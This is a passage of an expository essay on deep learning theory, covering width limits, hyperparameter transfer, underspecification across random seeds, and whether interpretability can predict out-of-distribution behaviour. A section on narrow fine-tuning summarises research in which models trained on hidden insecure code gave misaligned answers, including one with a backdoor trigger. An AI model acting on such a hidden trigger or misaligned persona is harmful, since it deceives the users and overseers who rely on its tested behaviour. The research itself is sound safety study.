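| r is small but not 0 | The limit with the first correction is accurate |
| r is much greater than 1 | The network behaves chaotically, and results vary too much between random starts for any simple description |

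A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has r = 0.01, so the first correction is of the order of 1% and the second of the order of 0.01%. Roberts and Yaida argue that most useful networks have small ratios, and that connections that skip layers extend the range in which the theory works. They checked their formulas by experiment but left the results out of the book, reasoning that readers can easily repeat the tests.

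This result gives both the size of the error and what controls it, which we need to know to decide whether a limit applies to a real network. However, the book deals mainly with plain layered networks, and a small correction to the distribution as a whole can still be a large correction to the probability of a rare output. Suppose the limit predicts a normal distribution in which outputs more than six standard deviations above the mean are dangerous. The probability of a dangerous output is about one in a billion. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger, the probability is about one in 40 million, or 25 times higher.

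### Settings that carry over from small models

These limits have been most clearly useful in practice for setting hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which developers choose before training. A good learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and trying many values on a large model takes a lot of compute.

The two-layer network shows how a limit can help a developer choose the learning rate for a large network by testing a small one. With s = 1/n, the gradient for each weight is proportional to 1/n. A training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, so we must set η = η₀ × n, with η₀ fixed, to move each weight by the same amount at every width. If a developer finds that η = 50 works best at a width of 100, then η₀ = 0.5, and the prediction for a width of 10,000 is η = 5,000. In a deeper network, a layer that connects n units to n others has n² weights,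 so each training example takes about 10,000 times less computation at the smaller width. Twenty trial runs with the small network would take about 0.2% as much computation as one run with the large network on the same data.

Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for networks of any depth. They write each hyperparameter as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, and ask which powers keep training from stalling or exploding as width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues report that every acceptable choice leads to features that either stay frozen or evolve. The version with evolving features is the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. In an experiment with transformers of various widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scaling, but stayed nearly constant under μP. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a large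 one.

Theory does not yet fully explain why this works so well. The limit guarantees only that the best settings eventually stop changing as the width grows, but the method is useful only if they stop changing at small widths. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network largely determine the best settings and stabilise quickly with width. Developers can also check the result directly, because a bad learning rate makes the loss worse, but no similar check would reveal a wrong prediction about a rare behaviour.

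### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues see these results as the beginnings of a scientific theory called learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, it would start from the equations of motion, here the learning rule, and derive how the weights, internal representations and performance change during training. They cite five kinds of evidence: solvable examples, useful limits, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and patterns that recur in very different networks.

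Linear networks, which have no ReLUs, are among the solvable examples. Let the output be a × b × x, where the correct product of the two weights is c. If a and b start equal and small, their product p changes during training as

dp/dt = 2p (c − p).

Starting from p = 0.001, the product reaches half its final value after 3.5 units of time if c = 1, and after 6.2 units if c = 0.5. In a larger linear network with suitable starting weights, each independent relationship in the data is learned according to an equation like this, so the network learns the strongest relationships first. Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

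One empirical law concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½hθ² for a weight θ, where h is the curvature. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time and training becomes unstable. Researchers found that when a typical network trains on all its data at every step, its greatest curvature rises and then hovers around 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, it levels off near 200. Theorists have since partly explained why the curvature stops rising. Overshooting makes the weights oscillate, and the oscillations push them towards regions of lower curvature.

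As an example of recurring patterns, Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. They also report that as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, although the apparent strength of this trend depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

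Simon and colleagues also answer several objections to the project. One is that researchers have tried for decades without finding a theory. They reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and quick, and that many more people now work on the problem. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that no theory exists because none has been found. Another objection is that present theories deal with objects far simpler than large language models. They accept that a full theory of such models will take a long time, but point out that partial theories, such as the one behind μP, already help developers. Some sceptics expect AI to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think human experts will remain involved, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read.

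For safety, the most important objection to learning mechanics is that a model's high-level behaviour matters and theories of weights are too detailed to capture it. Its proponents respond by comparing learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They consider all three necessary, but acknowledge that learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology and is too low-level to answer important questions about meaning on its own. So even a complete learning mechanics would not supply a bridge law connecting its terms to "deceptive".

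Researchers who study mechanisms in neural networks often assume that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that only a few features are active at a time. Learning mechanics could help them by showing when training leads to networks that meet these assumptions. But its predictions are mainly about averages and other coarse statistics, not rare failures.

### Does the theory depend on the data?

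A critic in the online discussion that compared networks to gases objected more specifically that results about wide networks hold more or less regardless of the training data, so they can't explain any behaviour that a network learns from sensible data but would not learn from random noise.

Many of the general laws do not depend on the training data. The rule η = η₀ × n, for example, is the same whether a network learns from encyclopedias or from random strings of letters. Predictions for particular networks depend more on the data. In the lazy limit, the trained function is K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y, which depends on every training input and answer. The theory can still separate structure from noise to some extent, because answers that match patterns with a large λ take less time to learn than random ones. However, K and the features do not adapt to the answers.

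Another participant replied that the objection applies to the classical NTK work but not to mean-field theory, which depends on the data. A mean-field theory describes the hidden units by a probability distribution and tracks how that distribution changes. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews dynamical mean-field theory, a version that follows the features as they change during training. Roughly, it describes a typical unit under the influence of all the others, and requires that influence to match what a population of such units would produce. When the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input data, these theories show that the first-layer weights grow in those directions. Rich networks can therefore learn such tasks from fewer examples than lazy ones.

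The critic accepted that the data enter into mean-field theory, but only in a coarse form, such as averages and correlations, which would not distinguish intelligent data from garbage. For example, suppose each item of data consists of three numbers that are 1 or −1. In one dataset, all three are independent coin tosses. In the other, the first two are independent coin tosses and the third is their product. In both datasets, every number has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two of the numbers are correlated. A theory that describes the data only by means, variances and pairwise correlations therefore gives the same results for both, even though only the second dataset follows an exact rule.

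Many solvable models have this limitation because they assume normally distributed inputs, and a normal distribution has no structure beyond its means and correlations. Mean-field theory does not itself have this limitation, since its equations could in principle include the full distribution of human text. But nobody can write that distribution down, and the equations would not explain what in the text teaches a model to deceive. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. Given this need, the critic suggested using mean-field theory to turn whatever people learn about the data into an understanding of networks.

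### Emergence as a limit

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses limits to define emergence. In the paper, E(N, P, K) is the performance of a model with P weights after K training steps on N examples. The model is defined as displaying emergent intelligence if E approaches a fixed value as N, P and K all go to infinity. A scaling law is then a bound on how quickly E approaches that value.

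Some researchers keep the width finite and let the depth go to infinity. They call the resulting infinitely deep network, if it exists, the limit architecture. Whether it exists depends on how each block of layers changes the difference between two inputs. Suppose every block multiplies its input by c. After 100 blocks, the difference has shrunk to about 0.003% of its original size if c = 0.9, and has grown almost 14,000-fold if c = 1.1. It stays the same only if c = 1.

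For nonlinear blocks, Shu and colleagues replace c with the Lip number. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a limit architecture exists exactly when two conditions hold. First, no block beyond some depth has a Lip number above 1. Second, the blocks approach a single final block T fast enough that the sum of their differences from T is finite. They conclude that emergence occurs only if the Lip number of T is exactly 1. By their analysis, models built like GPT-2 have a limit architecture, but models built like GPT-1 do not.

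The conditions may be useful for designing stable deep networks, but the definition of emergence is too broad. A model that always outputs 0 has the same performance at every size, so E has a limit and the model meets the definition of emergent intelligence. The requirement that the Lip number be 1 might exclude such cases, but it is not part of the definition.

The definition is also of little help with the sudden, unpredictable abilities that made emergence a safety concern. Suppose a model lacks an ability below some number of weights and has it above that number. Performance approaches the same limit whether the threshold is a billion weights or a trillion, so a developer can't use the existence of a limit to predict at what size the ability will appear. Shu and colleagues suggest that abrupt improvements appear when the performance measure is discontinuous, which is close to the earlier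 explanation that jumps come from the choice of metric.

A finite network can also work well without a limit architecture. GPT-1 had 12 layers, and even if each multiplied differences by 1.1, the total increase would be only about threefold. Roberts and Yaida consider a limit of infinite depth at fixed width "hopelessly complicated" and useless in practice. This doesn't directly contradict the work of Shu and colleagues, who assume that later blocks become more and more alike and do not amplify differences. But the two works show again that a network can have more than one "infinite version".

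### Unfamiliar inputs and rare failures

The lazy limit makes predictions under distribution shift. In the two-layer example, it gives a precise prediction for the input −3 after training on the single input 1, even though training included no negative inputs. The rich limit gives a different prediction. With s = 1/n, the random starting output vanishes as the width grows, so every trained network returns 0 at −3, while the outputs of lazy networks vary with a standard deviation of 2.1. The two limits agree exactly for positive inputs, so tests on those inputs cannot determine which limit to trust for negative ones.

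Convergence can also be slower for unusual inputs. In a rich network with 10,000 hidden units, the outputs at −3 have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the limiting value of 0 is very accurate. At −1,000, the standard deviation is about 7. A wider network would reduce it, but at any finite width, sufficiently extreme inputs can make the error arbitrarily large. This is non-uniform convergence, and Zhao includes non-uniform limits among the tools for studying emergence.

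These predictions concern a toy network. Simon and colleagues' survey of the field describes no tested prediction derived from a limit about how a large language model behaves under distribution shift or how often it fails in rare cases. Neither problem is among the ten open directions they list for the coming decade. ARC's method for wide networks can estimate the probability of rare outputs, but only when the weights are random.

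Fine-tuning may be a more promising place to apply the theory. If language models are nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning, developers can calculate the relevant kernel from the model's weights before fine-tuning begins. K(x, x′) would then estimate how training on an example of refusing one dangerous request, x′, changes the model's response to another request, x. Researchers already use neural tangent kernels to trace a model's outputs back to training examples. However, developers can calculate K(x, x′) only for requests that someone has already thought of.

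## What the training recipe leaves open under distribution shift

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must return a. Its output is ua + vb, where u and v are its weights. If a and b are always equal in the training data, every pair of weights with u + v = 1 fits perfectly. A network with u = 1 and v = 0 ignores b, and one with u = 0 and v = 1 ignores a. If a distribution shift then makes b equal to −a, the first network still returns a, but the second returns −a.

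A general argument against deducing a network's behaviour from its training recipe starts from the fact that the objective measures errors only on the training data. The objective therefore cannot distinguish between networks that give the same outputs on that data. Their behaviour on other inputs must depend on the tendencies of the architecture and the learning rule, and on chance, through the starting weights and the order of the examples.

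The argument fails if those tendencies are strong enough to determine how the network behaves under distribution shift. In the example, a and b are equal during training, so each step changes u and v by the same amount, and u − v keeps its starting value. If both weights start at 0, every training run ends with u = v = ½, and the network returns 0 whenever b = −a. We can deduce that output exactly, even though it is wrong. If the weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the output for a = 1 and b = −1 varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

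Theorists call such a tendency an implicit bias, and Zhao considers which preference training imposes to be one of the field's central questions. There are some results for simple cases. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers that rely on spurious features, such as the background of a picture, which predict the answer only in the training data. They derived from the data and from gradient descent why classifiers rely on these features even in easy tasks they could solve without them.

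### Same scores, different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified if it can return many networks that score about equally well on new data from the training distribution. These networks can have different defects. The paper distinguishes this from a flaw in the data, such as the one that led a skin-cancer classifier to rely on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so we would expect every network trained on them to use it and have the same defect.

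Their simplest example is an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1, so the two pairs cannot be distinguished from early case numbers. But the standard model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and 1.5% with the second. When the team fitted this kind of model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

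They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from a single pre-trained network. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
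|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have found the most robust copy by picking the one that scored best on ordinary images. For brightness changes and ObjectNet, however, the recipe determined the average accuracy quite closely.

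Underspecification also affected gender bias, a property closer to safety concerns. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They then measured how strongly each model associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, and researchers could not tell which ones from the usual test.

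### One hundred copies of BERT

The most striking differences between seeds came from an earlier experiment. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

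On new examples of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The team then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a model can get wrong if it looks only at which words occur. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. On sentences with an added phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

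McCoy and colleagues think training has many equally attractive solutions, so small random differences determine which one a network reaches. They expected even more variation if someone repeated the pre-training as well. D'Amour and colleagues later found that the pre-training seed does matter.

However, the copies performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of test sentences. No copy scored above 4% on passives, where the correct answer is that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers. Testing a few copies would have been enough to predict that the next one would fail on passives, but not whether it would correctly judge sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped.

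### How the data choose between two rules

Some training recipes leave little to chance, and the training data can determine whether they do. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network can form the right question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but English grammar requires moving "does". On such sentences, a network that follows grammar scores 100% and one that moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

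The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the kind of statement they copied affected which rule they learned for questions. In some statements, a clause such as "who doesn't sing" separates the subject from its verb. When no copied statement had such a clause, none of 50 networks with different seeds learned the grammatical rule. When every copied statement had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule. With mixtures, the result depended on the seed. Some training runs settled on one rule or the other, while others kept fluctuating. All the networks scored 100% on familiar questions.

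What the networks learned also depended on how many different grammatical structures the copied statements had. With fewer than five, the networks memorised the structures and could not extend the grammatical rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the grammatical rule.

An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. If half the networks score 0% and half score 100%, none scores near the mean of 50%. The experiment also suggests that developers can reduce underspecification by choosing the data well. But here they would have had to know both candidate rules in advance, and Qin and colleagues found the thresholds by training networks rather than deriving them. The team also cautions that results from such small, artificial tasks may not carry over to larger models.

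Some AI safety researchers are more hopeful about how networks generalise. They think a capable network trained on varied data has only a few plausible ways to do so. A model trained only on American streets might ignore the text on a French sign or mistake the sign for a similar American one, but it would not respond at random. If "do what people want" and "fool people" are two of a few options, a little extra information could be enough to select the right one. However, the experiment with questions had only two options, and with some datasets the network still learned the wrong one in every run.

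### When familiar inputs predict unfamiliar ones

The best evidence that recipes leave little open comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who tested more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line:

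| Training data | Shifted data | Models | Share of variation the line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A later collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A later collection made in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

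Suppose that, on the line for some shift, every model's probit-transformed accuracy falls by 0.5. A model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data would then score 69.1% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% would score 93.3%. Neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and other classical techniques often fell on the same line. More training or more data of the same kind moved a model along it.

This is compatible with the large differences between seeds, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared near-identical ones. If the accuracies of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a line that explains 99% of the variance still leaves a typical error of 2 points, which is almost as large as the variation between the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images.

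The line is also of limited use for unforeseen situations, because someone has to test several models on the shifted data to find it, and some shifts don't have one. Miller and colleagues found no such line for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that recognised tumours with 95% accuracy in familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% in the new one. The differences remained when the team averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs, so they did not come only from the random seed.

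Models that perform better on familiar data can even perform worse on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in several real-world datasets. In such cases, developers who select the model with the best score on familiar data will miss the models that handle the shift best. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

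Two later papers argue that the line depends largely on the choice of tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute it to benchmarks that leave out harmful changes in spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, attribute it to pooling dissimilar examples. Suppose 90% of the shifted images are ordinary and 10% show animals in unusual places. If a better model raises accuracy on the ordinary images from 80% to 90% but lowers it on the others from 60% to 40%, overall accuracy still rises from 78% to 85%.

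The second paper reports a search of existing benchmarks for groups of images on which the line does not hold. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and set aside images that were just hard to classify. A search like this could find a group by chance, so it matters that the images in each group also had something recognisable in common.

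Other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs without the right answers, for example from how far several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many of these methods and found that they fail when groups in the data differ by a strong spurious correlation. Without such a correlation, five methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 for different categories of images. So these estimates tend to fail when a model relies on the wrong feature, which is when an auditor most needs them.

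### Do larger models vary less?

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models vary less from one trained copy to another. BiT, the larger model, varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast. The comparison is imperfect because all the BiT copies started from the same pre-trained network, and ResNet-50 had little room to vary on the contrast test, where it got only 9% right.

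*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives a clearer counterexample, from 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of the smaller and larger versions of BERT on one language task. The standard deviation of test error across runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger one. The paper links the difference to unstable fine-tuning, which a better procedure might fix, and the test data was similar to the training data. Even so, size alone did not make the result more predictable. Training a very large model from scratch dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so there is little comparable evidence about the largest models.

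### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

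In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user said it was for a computer security class. The code for the class had the same kind of flaws, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. A natural explanation is that hiding flaws from an unsuspecting user fits a malicious character, and the training strengthened that character in general. In another experiment, the team included the flaws only when the request contained a certain trigger. The resulting model seemed normal in tests without the trigger and misaligned in tests with it.

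Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of the models had as few as half a billion weights. People who know these results can guess that training on subtly harmful answers may have broad effects, but they are generalising from experiments rather than deducing this from the recipe.

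Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, forecast the size of such changes before fine-tuning. They found a direction in a model's activations for a trait, such as malice, flattery or making up facts, by subtracting the average activations when the model avoided the trait from those when it displayed it. They then measured how much further the answers in a training set lay along this direction than the model's own answers to the same questions. Training sets with a larger difference generally produced models with more of the trait.

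This is progress, but the method can forecast only traits that someone has thought to measure. Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. Few auditors would have prepared a direction to measure that trait. The forecasts also depend on the model's activations before fine-tuning, so they use its weights as well as the new training data.

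### The geometry of the loss

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a more general account of which solutions learning favours. It starts from how far the weights can move from a solution before the loss rises noticeably. For a single weight θ, a loss of θ² stays below 0.0001 over an interval of length 0.02, while a loss of θ⁴ does so over an interval ten times as long.

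The theory measures how quickly this room shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. For small ε, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor, V(ε) is proportional to

ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. It is ½ for θ² and ¼ for θ⁴. For a model with d weights whose loss curves upwards in every direction, λ = d/2. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss barely changes, so their λ is usually much smaller.

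Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data. With n training examples, it favours the region of weights with the smallest value of roughly

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region. Suppose one solution has L = 0.01 and λ = 10, while another has L = 0 and λ = 100. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 192 and 921, so the simpler solution wins. With a million, they are about 10,138 and 1,382, and the more accurate one wins. The theory also predicts that the average error on new data from the same distribution exceeds its minimum by about λ/n.

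*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to estimate λ around a trained network by making random changes to the weights, while keeping them near the solution, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The estimates agreed well with known values for linear networks. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked λ as small transformers trained and used its changes to divide training into stages in which the networks acquired different abilities.

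In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks to infer a hidden linear rule from several examples and apply it to a new number. When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the networks first learned a general method that also works for rules outside the training data, then later switched to a method specialised for the training rules. The estimates of λ supported the explanation that the general method is simpler and the specialised one is more accurate on the training distribution.

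However, the team already knew both methods and how they behave on new rules. λ is a single number and cannot show what a network will do with an unfamiliar input. The small networks f and g have the same λ if only their output weights can vary, since the weight that differs between them has no effect on the training loss. It is also unclear how far the theory applies to ordinary training, which follows gradients instead of sampling weights by their probability. So far, the theory has been more useful for explaining why one known solution replaces another than for predicting an unknown one.

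### What the weights add

For a simple network with random starting weights, infinite-width theory can sometimes give the probability of each possible outcome. Otherwise, researchers usually estimate these probabilities by running the recipe many times. In the experiment with questions, none of 50 networks learned the grammatical rule from certain data, so we can be 95% confident that this recipe produces the rule less than about 6% of the time. A developer who trains only one very large model cannot estimate probabilities this way. Even if the developer knew that the recipe produces a dangerous model 10% of the time, they still wouldn't know whether this model is dangerous.

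The trained weights resolve that uncertainty because they record the result of all the random choices. In the example with a and b, the recipe leaves u − v random, but anyone with the weights can compute it and work out what the network will do when b = −a. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a more realistic case, wide networks with random, fixed first-layer weights and a trained second layer. For any such network, someone who knows its random weights can construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but hardly affects other networks from the same recipe.

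*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who also grouped the 100 copies of BERT by which basin of the loss their weights lie in. Two networks share a basin if the weights of one can be gradually changed into those of the other without the loss becoming high along the way. This grouping nearly matched the one based on the copies' performance on the sentences with rearranged words, with copies that used grammar mostly in one group and copies that relied on shared words mostly in the other.

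An auditor who knew this could test one copy from each group and predict how the rest would behave. But the auditor could not tell from the groups alone which one uses grammar. An auditor with only one network has nothing to compare it with, and would need to recognise the rule from the network's internals to predict its behaviour. Researchers have since tried to do this in a study of 270 small transformers.

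## Predicting unseen behaviour from a model's internals

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to sort strings of brackets into two classes, using strings that fit two different rules. They tried to predict from each network's internals which rule it would apply where the rules disagree.

The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. To apply it, we can keep a running count that rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing one, and reject the string if the count ever drops below zero. For the string)(() this gives:

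| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Running count | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts the string because the count ends at 0, but the nesting rule rejects it because the count falls to −1 at the third symbol.

Half of the training strings passed both rules, as (()()) does, and the other half failed both, as )) does. A network could therefore get every training string right with either rule. The 1,000 unfamiliar strings all passed the counting rule and failed the nesting rule, like the one in the table.

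All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their results on unfamiliar strings varied widely. Of these networks, 66 accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Changing only the random seed could shift the share of unfamiliar strings rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

Another 18 networks accepted an unfamiliar string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the ones they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that these networks suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

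### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues recorded how much attention each attention head gave to every position when the network produced its output at the end of the string. They called a position a violation if the running count there is negative. A head tracks violations if it gives every violation more attention than any other position, or gives every violation less. In the table, only position 3 is a violation, so a head that gave it half of its attention and every other position a tenth would qualify. The team called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

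No single-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because very few two-layer networks learned to count. A better measure is the AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

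| Evidence for the prediction | New networks, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Weight decay is how strongly training shrinks the weights. A developer who had already trained many similar networks would predict behaviour better from the settings alone. The internals become useful when the settings are new, as they usually are for a new large model, but 0.73 is far from reliable.

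The team repeated the study on 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, each with about 19 million weights. As in Qin and colleagues' experiments, the training data fitted both the grammatical rule and the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. In 59 networks, a head in the first three layers regularly gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that predicting a network's rule from whether it has such a head would be right for 57 of the 79 networks, while always guessing "grammatical" would be right for 53.

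### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Some hierarchical heads in the bracket networks always favoured violations. More of them favoured violations when the string's running count ended below zero, and the other positions when it did not. Li and colleagues call this second group sign-matching heads.

To find out what the heads contribute, the team made every head in a network spread its attention evenly. On unfamiliar strings, networks whose heads favoured violations then followed the nesting rule less closely, as we would expect if those heads help to apply it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. So a sign-matching head is evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, even though the head works against that rule. Sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

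Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). This is a problem for the common audit in which researchers switch off part of a model, see little change and conclude that the part doesn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

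In the networks that formed questions, disabling the heads that had predicted the grammatical rule changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore present the sign-matching heads as proof that a head can predict behaviour without causing it, not as a general result.

### Checking one answer at a time

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to tell from the activations of a single, much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8 billion weights), whether a particular answer was correct. Their five tasks were naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, judging whether a price lies in a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry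 Potter.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research had matched to the model by causal abstraction. For questions about whether a price falls within a range, the algorithm has two intermediate variables. A is true if the price is above the lower limit, B is true if it is below the upper limit, and the answer is "yes" if both are true. Suppose the model handles questions in dollars well, and we want to check its "yes" when asked whether a 7-lira item costs between 5 and 10 lira.

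1. Using dollar questions, the researchers find the directions in the model's activations that carry A, by swapping values between runs.
2. They run the model on the lira question and record the values along these directions.
3. They choose a dollar question that the model answered correctly, such as whether a $6 item costs between $8 and $12. Here A is false and B is true, so the answer is "no".
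4. They run the dollar question again with the values from the lira question inserted. The model's "yes" to the lira question requires A to be true, so the answer to the dollar question should now change to "yes".
5. They repeat this with other dollar questions, and test B in the same way. The more often the expected answer appears, the more likely it is that the model's answer about lira is correct.

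If the expected answers don't appear, the model probably reached its "yes" in some other way, and the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

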